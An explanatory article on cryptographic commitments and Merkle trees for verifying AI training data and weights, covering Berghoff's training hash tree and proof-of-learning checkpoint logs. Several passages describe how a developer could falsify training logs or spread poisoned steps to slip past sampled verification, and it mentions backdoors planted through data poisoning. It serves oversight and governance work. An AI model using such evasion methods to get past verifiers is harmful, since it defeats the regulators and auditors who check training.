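# Cryptographic commitments for AI models and training data

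## Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. An AI developer can compute one from a model's files, such as its trained parameters, training data and code, publish the value, and produce the files later. Whoever receives the files recomputes the value and checks that it matches the published one. Cryptographers developed this method for documents and messages long before modern AI. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it to neural network training so that an auditor, a regulator or a foreign state can check what a developer declared.

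Suppose a developer tells a regulator in March which model it has trained and on what data. In September the model turns out to give unusually good advice on growing pathogens, and the regulator asks for the training data. The developer could hand over a cleaned-up dataset and a slightly different model and claim that these are the March files. The regulator might not be able to tell, because an altered file need not show any trace of the change. The regulator could have demanded full copies in March, but *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) lists four faults in this arrangement, which it calls a "digital safety-deposit box": the keeper can read everything, large files are expensive to send and store, the keeper may lose or corrupt its copy, and nothing prevents the keeper from colluding with the depositor. The first fault is probably enough to rule out the arrangement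 for a company whose parameters and data are its main trade secrets. To solve the privacy and size problems, Haber and Stornetta proposed depositing a hash of the file instead of the file itself.

### Hashes and collisions

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short value of fixed length. The one that comes up most often here is SHA-256, specified in the *Secure Hash Standard* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute. It accepts any input shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits, about 2.3 million terabytes, and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated.

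There are far more possible files than hashes, so some different files must have the same hash. Two different files x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′) are called a collision. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find a collision. For a 256-bit hash with no known weakness, finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

Everything else depends on this property, as Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) showed with a mock prediction in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They announced a year ahead that they had predicted the winner with a Sony PlayStation 3, and as proof they published the hash of a document naming that person. They had actually prepared twelve PDF files with that same hash, each naming a different winner (Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and so on). They used MD5, an older hash function in which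 other researchers had found collisions in 2004. Each PDF contained a hidden image with space for random-looking bytes, which they filled with eleven computed collisions. Each collision took less than two days to compute on one PlayStation and one ordinary PC. Inspecting one of the files, even bit by bit, would not have revealed that the other eleven existed.

A developer that used MD5 could do the same with a clean dataset and a dirty one, and a file of model parameters presumably has far more room for meaningless bytes than a PDF. Because the developer chooses both files, it must be unable to find any two files with the same hash, which is a stronger requirement than an outsider being unable to match the hash of a given file.

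### From a hash to a commitment

To commit to data m, the developer draws a random value r, say 256 bits long, and publishes

C = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. Cryptographers call r a nonce, a value for use only once. The developer keeps r and m secret. Later it opens the commitment by producing both, and the regulator recomputes C. If the developer has lost either, it cannot open the commitment. Collision resistance makes the commitment binding: the developer cannot open it to different data. The nonce makes it hiding: before the opening, C reveals nothing useful about m. The nonce should have a fixed length, because a developer that could decide afterwards where the nonce ends and the data begins could open one value to two different files just by moving the boundary.

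Without the nonce, someone can recover guessable data from its hash by trying every possible value. Ed Felten of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, gave the standard example in 2012. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a laptop can hash them all in less time than it takes to fetch a cup of coffee. Someone who has built an index beforehand can look up any hash at once. The FTC repeated the warning in July 2024, describing hashes of such small sets as "trivially reversible through guess and check".

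Some of the files behind a model are just as guessable. A short configuration file might record a learning rate (20 plausible values), a batch size (10), a number of layers (100), a layer width (50), a context length (10) and a dataset version (20). That makes 200 million combinations, a fifth of the Social Security example, and a rival who knows the file's layout can try them all. A public dataset is even easier to identify, because the rival can hash each well-known dataset once and compare. With a 256-bit nonce in front of the file, the rival would have to guess the nonce as well. Nobody can guess the billions of numbers in a trained model's parameters, but a bare hash would still reveal that a "new" model was an exact copy of one already on the internet.

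Collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding, since a function could be collision resistant and still leak part of its input. Stanford lecture notes on cryptography argue for both properties by treating the hash function as if it were truly random, a step they describe as controversial. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* (1996) describes a different construction that needs only collision resistance and is proven secure even against a receiver with unlimited computing power.

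Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, use the simple form on a small model. They write the parameters, each rounded to eight decimal places, and the nonce into a text record with its fields in a fixed order, then take the record's SHA-256 hash. A commitment binds exact bytes, so the same model saved in another layout has a different hash. The developer therefore has to fix the format as well as the content.

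### A Merkle tree by hand

A developer who commits to a training set with one hash can open that commitment only by revealing the whole set. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, is a tree of hashes. Its top hash, the root, commits to many pieces of data, which the developer can reveal one at a time.

Two toy rules are enough to build one with pencil and paper. To hash an item, multiply it by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits. To combine two hashes, take 3 times the left one plus 7 times the right one plus 1, and again keep the last two digits. With the numbers 12, 45, 30 and 81 standing for four documents, the tree comes out like this:

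```
               root 75
              /       \
           88           30
          /  \         /  \
        87    18     13    70
        |     |      |     |
        12    45     30    81
```

The third document, 30, gives 7 × 30 + 3 = 213, so its hash is 13. Combining 13 with its neighbour 70 gives 39 + 490 + 1 = 530, so the combined hash is 30. Combining 88 with this hash gives 264 + 210 + 1 = 475, so the root is 75, and the developer publishes only that number.

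To open the third document, the developer hands over the document, the neighbouring hash 70, the hash 88 from the other half of the tree, and the position of each. The regulator repeats the three calculations and arrives at the root, 75, without seeing the other documents. If the developer had claimed that the third document was 31, the same calculations would have produced 20, then 51, then 22, which does not match the root.

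These toy rules are easy to cheat, though. A developer that wants to pass off 31 can supply 67 as the neighbouring hash instead of 70. Because 3 × 20 + 7 × 67 + 1 is also 530, the calculation still ends at 75. The pairs (13, 70) and (20, 67) are a collision. The real tree is binding only because nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256.

An opening stays short even for a large tree, because each extra level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold and adds one hash to the opening. For a billion documents, the developer hands over about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in all.

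Whether a Merkle root is strictly binding depends on how the tree is built. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an internet specification for public logs of website certificates, puts a 0 byte in front of a document before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without such a distinction, someone could present the pair (87, 18) as a document and so open the same root as a list of two documents. The regulator would probably notice that the "documents" were gibberish, but the commitment would no longer be strictly binding. Xu and colleagues make no such distinction, and they repeat the last hash where a level has an odd number of them, so a list of three documents has the same root as that list with its last document repeated. Committing to the number of documents as well prevents this.

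Opening a Merkle tree commitment can also reveal other documents, because each opening discloses a neighbouring hash. If that is the bare hash of a well-known book, anyone can recognise the book. Berghoff (2020) writes in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that hashes from intermediate levels leak nothing about the data, but this is true only if nobody can guess the data beneath them. Hashing each document with its own nonce prevents such guessing.

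The root binds the trainer to the list the trainer hashed, but it doesn't prove that training used that list. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they also claim that the root binds the trainer to the exact dataset it used. Their own record of a training run computes the root from document identifiers, not from the text, so a developer could replace the text behind an identifier without changing the root.

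### A trusted time and a single public copy

A hash does not show when it was computed, so a developer that computes a commitment in September can claim to have computed it in March. A timestamping service can add the date to the hash and sign the result, but the service could collude with the developer. Haber and Stornetta addressed this by linking the certificates, so that each one includes the previous client's hash and a hash of the links before that. To backdate a September document to March, the service would have to change certificates that other clients have held since March. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

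*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many clients' hashes in a tree and printing its root in a newspaper each day. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, which makes the printed root very hard to tamper with. Each client only needs to keep its document and the few hashes on the path to the root.

A time-stamp shows that the data existed by a certain date, but the developer may have created them long before. To show that the data did not exist before a date, the developer has to include in them a fact that nobody could have predicted, such as that day's newspaper headlines.

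Commitments also need to be public because a developer could otherwise send one to a regulator in Washington and a different one to a regulator in Brussels. Both would be binding and open correctly, so each regulator would be satisfied. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving certificate log can likewise show inconsistent views to different clients, so their specification treats each log as a trusted third party. A developer could also time-stamp ten versions of its dataset and later open the most flattering one, as in the PlayStation trick but without needing collisions. Preventing this requires one public place where everyone sees the same value, and a rule for which value counts for which model.

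If someone later breaks the hash function, old commitments are no longer reliable evidence unless the developer renewed them before the break. Bayer and colleagues showed that a time-stamp can be renewed by time-stamping the document and its old certificate together under a better method. Their earlier paper had proposed renewing the certificate alone, but they point out that this fails if the weakness is in the hash function. The developer therefore has to keep the original files so that it can hash them again.

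### The vocabulary of training

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from weights that are usually random and changes them in many small steps. At each step, the program measures the network's error on a small group of training examples, called a batch, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments. Many optimizers keep running averages of earlier adjustments. These averages, called the optimizer state, are needed to continue a run exactly as it would have gone. A seed is the starting number for the pseudo-random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, with the optimizer state where needed.

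In symbols, a step takes weights w, optimizer state s and batch B and gives new weights and a new state:

(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = T(wₜ, sₜ, Bₜ),

where the code, the settings and the seed determine T. Berghoff describes training as a chain of such steps, and puts the ingredients of the whole chain under one hash tree. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses separate commitments for the weights, the optimizer state and the data. The party whose claims are under examination, usually the developer or the operator of a data centre, is the prover. The party that examines them is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same two words for states that check each other's compliance with a treaty.

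### Three questions

Comparing hashes is most of what is needed to check that two files are the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes hashing the weights and the code when evaluators test a model, and confirming that the hashes match those from training and from deployment. This would happen inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that shields a computation from the machine's owner. Without that protection, an operator could hash one file and run another. The paper estimates that the technique is one to four years from practical use.

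Commitments to a dataset and a set of weights do not show that the declared training run produced those weights. A developer can commit to both honestly and on time even if they are unrelated. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their records establish integrity but not that anyone carried out the computation correctly. The natural check is to repeat the training and compare hashes. Berghoff assumes that the same inputs always give the same result, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) holds that a repeated training run would not reproduce the same bits, so a mismatch would prove nothing.

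Commitments to one training run can be complete and truthful even if the developer carried out a second run and never mentioned it. No file the developer reveals can rule that out, so the evidence has to come from outside the files. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to compute accounting, which means measuring how much calculation the chips performed and checking whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

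## 2020: one hash tree for a whole training procedure

In May 2020 Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed committing to everything that defines a training procedure with the root of a single hash tree. He was concerned with poisoning, in which an attacker adds crafted examples to the training data so that the network misbehaves on certain inputs. Nobody can reliably determine from a network's weights what happened during training, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the few inputs that matter. Under Berghoff's scheme, the developer discloses the training data afterwards, and a verifier can check that training used them. Someone still has to search the data for poison, and Berghoff considered the existing methods unreliable.

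### The tree and its signature

Berghoff's tree has five branches:

```
signed root
 ├─ 1  metadata: number of steps and checkpoints, layout of the rest
 ├─ 2  architecture: layers, neurons per layer, order of the weights
 ├─ 3  training rule: error formula, optimizer, seeds, other settings
 ├─ 4  data list: the number and hash of every training example
 └─ 5  checkpoints, each with
        a  the number of training steps so far
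        b  the weights and the optimizer state
        c  the numbers of the examples for the steps that follow
        d  anything else a re-run needs, such as the state of the
           random number generator
```

The root is the hash of the five concatenated branch hashes. Branch 5 is a Merkle tree over the checkpoints, so the developer can open one checkpoint without opening the others. The tree does not contain the training examples themselves. Branch 4 contains only their hashes, and branch 5 refers to them by number, so an example used in three training steps has one hash in branch 4 and three references in branch 5.

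The developer then signs the root. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the root is the developer's and prevents an outsider from substituting another. But it does not show when the developer signed, so the developer could sign the root of a second, more flattering tree a year later. Berghoff does not ask for a public time-stamp, and without one the scheme protects better against an intruder than against a dishonest developer.

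### Checking everything or a sample

For a complete check, the developer gives the verifier the contents of the tree and all the training data. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the root and compares each example with its hash in branch 4. Then it repeats the whole training run from the initial weights and checks whether it gets the same final weights.

The tree needs no intermediate checkpoints for this, and Berghoff leaves out even the final weights. He can do so because he assumes training is deterministic, which means a root that fixes the ingredients also fixes the outcome. Without determinism, one root could lead to many different final weights, and an honest developer could fail the last check. Ordinary training on graphics processors (GPUs) does not repeat exactly, because the hardware introduces small rounding differences. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI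 training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts bit-exact determinism, meaning that repeating a computation gives the same bits, first among the changes it would require of developers.

A complete check takes as much computing as the original run and exposes all the data, so Berghoff also describes a partial one. The developer saves checkpoints during training and puts them in the tree. Afterwards the verifier picks some stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. For each stretch, the developer opens both checkpoints and supplies the data, and the verifier repeats only those steps. The developer must not know in advance which stretches will be checked, or it could cheat undetected in the others.

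How much does a sample catch? If there are m stretches, the developer has falsified a of them and the verifier re-runs v at random, the chance that the verifier misses all the false ones is about

p ≈ (1 − a/m)ᵛ ≈ exp(−av/m).

If 5 of 2,500 stretches are false and the verifier re-runs 50, the developer escapes detection about 90% of the time. To bring this down to 10%, the verifier would have to re-run about 920 stretches, more than a third of the training. Berghoff suggests that an attacker who falsifies so few stretches can use only a little poisoned data, which might make the attack ineffective. This now looks too hopeful, because *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.

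Berghoff noticed that the attacker doesn't have to keep the amount of poisoned data small. It can declare that a stretch of training took 100 steps when it really took 10,000, nearly all of them on poisoned data. Only that stretch is false, so a verifier who re-runs 50 of the 2,500 stretches misses it 98% of the time. The verifier could favour stretches in which the weights moved unusually far, but the attacker could also falsify the next few checkpoints to make the movement look evenly spread. The formula would then apply again.

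### What the hashes have to cover

A declared workload is the computation a developer says it ran: the code, data, settings, starting weights and result. Berghoff meant his list to include everything a verifier needs to reproduce the workload, and he wanted developers to agree on a standard version. The list includes the optimizer and the error formula but omits program code, library versions and number formats.

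Later lists are longer. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a company that pays a cloud provider to train a model. Before training starts, the company publishes Merkle roots of the initial model and the dataset, together with the batch size, stopping rule, preprocessing, data order, seeds, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. Each leaf of their trees includes its own position in the list, which also prevents the confusion between a list and the same list with its last item repeated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a single value,

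C = H(H(specification), root of the dataset, root of the initial weights),

where the specification describes one complete training step in a form that a machine can read.

A weights file contains many tensors, which are arrays of numbers. In the common safetensors format, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes it, a header lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and the raw bytes follow. The format does not preserve the tensors' original order, and according to *ZipLLM* (2025) many files store them alphabetically. So two programs can save the same model with its tensors in different orders, which gives the files different hashes. The hashes also differ if one program writes 32-bit numbers and the other 16-bit ones, or if one splits a large model into 30 files (called shards) and the other into 60.

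The remedy is to normalise the files before hashing them: the developer can hash each tensor separately, together with its name, shape and number format, and arrange the hashes by name in one tree. The root then stays the same however the files are ordered or divided. The tree should also fix the number of tensors, because a verifier that checks only the tensors it receives will not notice if one is missing. Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, tested this gap on model releases that came with several proofs about how the model was merged or converted. In 36 cases they left out a required proof or replaced it with the wrong one. A checker that looked only at the submitted proofs accepted all 36, while one that compared them with a list fixed beforehand rejected all 36 and accepted the six honest releases.

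Rounding doesn't work well as a form of normalisation. Xu and colleagues round to eight decimal places to avoid small numerical differences between machines. But the last bit of a 32-bit weight near 0.01 is worth about 10⁻⁹. If such weights differed only in that bit, about one in ten would still round to a different value, and a single one is enough to change the hash.

To continue a run from a checkpoint, a verifier usually needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. Berghoff includes this state and estimates that it doubles the storage. That is right for the simplest optimizer with memory, which stores one value per weight, but Adam, which he also mentions, keeps two running averages per weight and so triples the total. A re-run also needs some smaller items. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (2026) lists the step counter, the schedules, the state of each random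 number generator, the position in the data and the numerical precision.

Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters and hashed its data, weights, optimizer state and gradients (the computed adjustments) after every step. The hashing added about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on six machines. They attribute much of this to copying the values out of the GPUs before hashing them, and plan to hash on the GPUs instead.

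Before training a language model on web pages, the developer filters them, removes duplicates and runs a tokenizer, which cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. A root over the raw pages lets a regulator read what the developer collected, but not see what remained after filtering. The developer can instead commit to the data used in training with a root over the tokens, though nobody can read those without the tokenizer. It is probably safest to commit to the data at each stage and to the program that turns one stage into the next. Berghoff similarly proposes extending the method back to the collection and preparation of the data.

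The order of the training data matters as much as its content, so Donaghy and colleagues define the data as one fixed sequence. Seeded random generators determine which source (web, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source and the order of the documents within each file. The program then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, so removing one duplicate near the beginning changes nearly every later window. Ordinary data loaders also change the order when the number of GPUs changes, so Donaghy and colleagues fix the sequence before dividing it among the GPUs.

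A hash of the developer's source code covers only a small part of what runs. The code calls libraries, which call kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, and a compiler decides which machine instructions carry them out. That choice can affect the results. To calculate a × b + c, for example, some instructions round once at the end and others also round after the multiplication, so the last bit can differ. The developer should therefore hash the complete software installation, including libraries, compiler and drivers, and record the type of GPU.

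Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues disagree that the code needs a hash. In their design, the developer would prove that its machines carried out the specification, so it would not matter which program they ran. But the design has not been built, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. Until then, a verifier who wants to repeat the training needs the code.

**Seeds and settings.** A seed reproduces the same random numbers only when used with the same generator. Donaghy and colleagues point out that each kind of chip comes with its own generator, so one seed gives different random numbers on an ordinary processor, on NVIDIA's GPUs and on Apple's. They use a generator that computes the value at position i directly from the seed and i, so every machine gets the same one. The record should also include settings that seem minor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes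 a hash of its list of settings. It also fixes the number of processor threads and turns off autotuning, in which a library tries several kernels and keeps the fastest, mainly to get steadier time measurements. But autotuning could also select a different kernel, with different rounding, in a re-run.

Developers often choose an easily guessed seed such as 42, so a seed in the settings file can't replace the random nonce that prevents the commitment from revealing its contents.

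### A model of 405 billion parameters

The largest networks Berghoff had in mind had about 134 million parameters and took up half a gigabyte. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work with a model of 405 billion. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy is

405,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

The developer cuts this into pieces of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), which gives about 772,000 pieces, and hashes each one. The Merkle tree needs 20 levels of pairing, because 19 levels have room for only 524,288 leaves. To open one piece, the developer hands over the piece and 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, which add 640 bytes. The verifier computes 21 hashes and compares the last one with the published root. The verifier has then seen 524,288 of the weights, about one in 772,000.

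Smaller pieces reveal less of a secret model at each opening, but their hashes take up more space in total. With 1 MiB pieces, all the hashes in the tree take up about 50 MB for 810 GB of data. Berghoff put only 16 weights under each hash, and his hashes took up about half as much space as the weights.

Each tensor should start a new piece, so that adding a byte to the header changes only the header's piece. If the developer instead cuts the file every 1,048,576 bytes, that extra byte shifts everything after it by one byte, and practically all 772,000 hashes change. The same method works for the Adam averages, which at 4 bytes each would add another 3.2 TB to every checkpoint of this model.

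### Same bytes and same behaviour

Suppose one bit changes in those 810 GB. If it is the last bit of a weight, that weight changes by less than 1%, too little to noticeably affect what the model writes. If it is the highest bit of the exponent, a weight of 0.01 becomes roughly 3 × 10³⁶ and the model probably produces nonsense. The root changes completely in both cases. A verifier with both trees can follow the mismatch down to the piece that changed, but can't tell from the hashes whether the change matters.

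Far larger changes can leave a model's behaviour almost intact. A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It answers most questions much as the original does, yet almost none of its bytes match. According to *ZipLLM*, many online repositories contain several files of one model that differ only in how it was quantised. Each file has its own hash.

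Someone can even change the file without changing the function at all. Take a tiny network with two hidden neurons that computes

2 · max(0, 3x) + 5 · max(0, 4x).

Its weights file might list 3, 4, 2, 5. If the two neurons swap places, the file lists 4, 3, 5, 2, and the network computes the same sum in the other order. A layer of 1,000 neurons has so many possible orders that their number has 2,568 digits, and each order gives a different hash. (With more than two neurons the rounding can differ slightly, but not enough to matter.)

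A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but a mismatch does not show that the models differ in any useful sense. A developer could reorder the neurons of a committed model and release the result as a new one. An honest developer that serves customers a compressed version of its committed model will also produce a mismatch. If the developer also commits to the conversion program, the verifier can run it on the original model and compare the output with the served model, provided that the conversion is deterministic.

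If the developer does not cooperate, the verifier can only measure similarity. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares samples of two models' weights on a scale where 1 means that the samples point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The program that converts such files rearranges some rows of the weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir had to undo this reordering to get the result. In a test with 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs, their tool produced no false positives, but the test was small and run by two independent developers.

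A high score still does not mean that two models behave alike. One model in the test was a fine-tune, a model trained further on new data. It scored 0.9998 against its parent, higher than the 4-bit copy of Mistral, and the tool mislabelled it as a quantised copy. Deliberate reordering prevents the direct comparison from working. Bin Adil and Aamir add a measure that survives reordering, but acknowledge that published attacks have defeated such measures too. They claim only that the weights are statistically consistent with one model deriving from another. This is useful for deciding where to investigate, but is much weaker evidence than a matching hash.

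### Presence and absence in a committed dataset

If a developer's committed dataset includes a novelist's book, the developer can prove it to her with a Merkle path, the short list of neighbouring hashes that leads from the book up to the root. The developer can't produce such a path for a book that isn't in the dataset without finding a hash collision. A false path would end at the same root as the real tree but start from a different document than the one at that position, so at some level two different inputs must have given the same hash. The verifier also needs to know how many documents the tree has, so that it can insist on a path of the right length.

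Proving that a book is absent is harder. The documents in Berghoff's tree are in whatever order the developer chose, so the book could be anywhere, and opening a thousand other documents proves nothing about the rest. The developer could disclose the hashes of all the documents, a manageable 32 GB for a billion documents, but anyone could then test the list for every known book and web page. Giving each document its own nonce prevents outsiders from doing this, but the verifier then has to go through every document or every nonce.

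Sorting the hashes makes the proof that a document is absent short. The hashes in the earlier toy tree, 87, 18, 13 and 70, become 13, 18, 70 and 87 when sorted, and the same toy rules give a root of 39. Suppose someone asks whether document 50 is in the tree. Its hash is 7 × 50 + 3 = 353, which the toy rules cut to its last two digits, 53. The developer opens the second and third positions, which contain 18 and 70. A hash of 53 would have to be between them, but the two positions are adjacent, so document 50 is not in the tree. With a billion documents, the two openings need at most 60 hashes, less than 2 kilobytes.

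This works only if the tree is sorted. A developer that wanted to hide document 50 could put its hash after 87 and open 18 and 70 as before. Someone has to check the order of the whole list once, or the developer has to prove it another way. Sorting also conflicts with separate nonces, because a verifier can work out where a document belongs only if all the hashes follow one known rule. One secret value for the whole tree would keep outsiders from guessing, but any verifier who learns it can test guesses against every hash it sees. Since sorting destroys the training order, the developer needs a second tree to record that order and has to show that both trees contain the same documents.

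A proof of absence covers only one exact sequence of bytes. The dataset may still contain the same novel from another website, with different line breaks or without the title page. A dishonest developer could add a space to every document before hashing it and then truthfully prove that none of the originals is in the set. Normalising the text first, by removing extra spaces and converting everything to lower case, catches the crudest tricks. *Training Witnesses* adds a rolling hash, which a program can update with little computation as it moves along a text, so that a verifier can check fragments of the training data as well as whole documents. But a paraphrase, a translation or a detailed summary may share no long fragment with the original, even though a model could learn much the same from it. Someone has to read or search the text itself to find those.

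## 2021 to 2022: checkpoint logs and the problem of a false record

Berghoff's check works only if repeating a training run gives exactly the same weights. In practice it rarely does, so Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a check that tolerates a small difference. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over ownership. Suppose a company trains a model, someone steals the weights, and both claim to have trained it. Both have the same file, so the weights can't settle the dispute. But only the company has copies of the model from the middle of training. A thief, they argue, could not produce a convincing set of these without doing at least as much computation as the training took. They call the saved record a proof-of-learning, and they require that on average

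cost of checking ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of faking.

A company that hands parts of its training to outside computers could use the same record to check that they did the work.

### The log and the re-run

Much like Berghoff's tree, the log contains checkpoints saved every k training steps, the numbers and hashes of the examples, and the settings. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it, preferably with a time-stamp. The developer can keep the examples themselves until the verifier asks for them, but can't make up more suitable ones then, because the hashes of the originals are already in the log.

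The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test compares each layer with the distribution the developer named. Without this test, a thief could train the stolen model a little further and claim to have started from a lucky random draw. The test is sensitive to even a little training. In one network that Jia and colleagues tried, at least one layer failed it after 7 training steps on average, and in another after a single step, when both networks were still barely better than guessing.

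A developer that started from an existing model needs a log for that model too, and so on back to a randomly initialized model. Every log has to pass, so the check is less reliable for long chains. If an honest log passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten honest logs passes only about 90% of the time.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. It re-runs each of these segments as in Berghoff's partial check, but then measures how far its result W′ is from the logged checkpoint W. The segment passes if

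d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance, for example the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and δ is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues check the largest steps because honest training proceeds in small ones, while an invented log probably contains a jump somewhere. Their networks trained for 78,000 steps in 200 epochs. A verifier who re-ran 200 random steps would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding a single false one, but re-running the largest step in each epoch would be certain to find it if it was the largest in its epoch. Berghoff had considered a similar approach and warned that an attacker could spread the movement over more steps. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection is weaker against someone who knows Q, and suggest adding some random checks.

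### Measured errors and costs

Jia and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small images. To find out what counts as a large difference, they trained several copies of each network with different starting weights and data orders. The average distance between two copies was about 71 for ResNet-20 and 58 for ResNet-50. They express every re-run error as a fraction of this average distance.

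Repeating a single step of ResNet-20's training gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights, data order and settings gave 0.955. The repeated network ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained one, because tiny differences from the hardware and software libraries had built up. Switching on the library's deterministic operations reduced the error to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help with ResNet-50.

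Errors accumulate when a training run is repeated, so a verifier can't just repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. It has to restart each segment from a logged checkpoint. The tolerance must be larger than the biggest honest error and smaller than the reference distance, and the gap between the two is wide when the segments are short. Jia and colleagues suggest starting with the average size of a few training updates, and mention that the law could prescribe acceptable values.

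They also considered saving storage by keeping only hashes of the checkpoints in a Merkle tree, but rejected this because hashes can't show whether re-run weights are within the tolerance. A developer can still commit to each checkpoint by publishing its hash, but the verifier needs the actual weights at both ends of a segment.

How expensive is all this? Many developers save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, and Jia and colleagues found that this kept the re-run error well below 1, so the log need not take up any extra storage. Their own formula shows a catch, however. In each epoch of S steps the verifier repeats Q × k of them, so the share of the training it has to repeat is

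Q × k / S.

With one checkpoint per epoch, k equals S, and checking even one segment per epoch means repeating the entire training. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the verifier repeats only a tenth of the training, but the log contains 2,000 checkpoints. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, these take up about 2 GB. For the 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section, they would take up 1.6 million GB, even without the optimizer state.

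Checking can also expose a lot of data. Over E epochs, the verifier can expect to see a share

1 − (1 − Q × k / S)ᴱ

of the training set. If it repeats only one step per epoch, about 0.26% of the computation, it still sees 40% of the pictures, because every picture comes round again in each of the 200 epochs. The exposure would be much smaller for a language model that reads most documents only once. There, a verifier who repeats 1% of the training sees about 1% of the data.

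### A false log that opens correctly

If a developer invents a log and publishes its hash, the hash commits the developer to that false log. A toy network with a single weight can illustrate this. Each training step takes a batch of two numbers and moves the weight halfway towards their average. The weight starts at 0. The developer trains on 30 and 50, which average 40, so the weight moves to 20. The developer then trains on 10 and 70, which also average 40, so the weight moves to 30.

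In this example, 70 stands for a document the developer was not allowed to use. The table shows the true run and two false logs the developer could publish instead. The hashes follow the earlier toy rule, which multiplies by 7, adds 3 and keeps the last two digits.

```
              start   batch 1   weight   batch 2   weight
true run        0     30, 50      20     10, 70      30

crude log       0     30, 50      20     10, 30      30
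  hashes        3     13, 53      43     73, 13      13

careful log     0     30, 50      20     35, 45      30
  hashes        3     13, 53      43     48, 18      13
```

In the crude log, the developer has replaced 70 with 30. It publishes the hashes and opens them all a month later, and the regulator finds that they all match. This shows that the log hasn't changed since the hashes were published, but the training it records never happened. The regulator finds this out only by repeating the second step. The average of 10 and 30 is 20, so the weight would have stayed at 20, but in the log it moves to 30.

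The careful log is worse. The developer has replaced both numbers with 35 and 45, which still average 40. All the hashes match and the re-run ends at 30 as declared, even though the developer never trained on either number. A stronger hash function would not help, because the developer has correctly hashed a false statement rather than found a collision.

The hashes are still useful because a dishonest developer must fabricate the whole history before it knows which segments the verifier will check. Without them, it could wait for the verifier's choice and fabricate only those segments.

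### The thief and the developer

Proof-of-learning was meant to stop an outsider who has the final weights but none of the earlier checkpoints. The outsider must invent a complete training history that ends at exactly those weights. A developer that lies about its own model already has a real history and only needs to change the parts it wants to hide. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares the log to an album of photographs taken while someone builds a Lego castle. Someone who stole the finished castle would find it hard to make the album without rebuilding the castle, but the builder already has the album and only needs to repaint some of the bricks in a few pictures.

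The developer may also be willing to pay more than a thief to fake a log. A thief gains nothing by faking one if it costs as much as training the model, so Jia and colleagues regard the method as secure when faking is at least that expensive. But a developer that would lose its licence if the truth came out might spend several times the cost of the original run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore ask for protection against a developer using any feasible amount of computation.

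They divide this protection into two conditions. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from the declared data, such as those in the crude log. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would have produced the same weights through honest training. The careful log shows that the toy network lacks uniqueness. To get closer to it, Choi and colleagues limit the developer's choices before training starts, for instance by fixing the order of the data.

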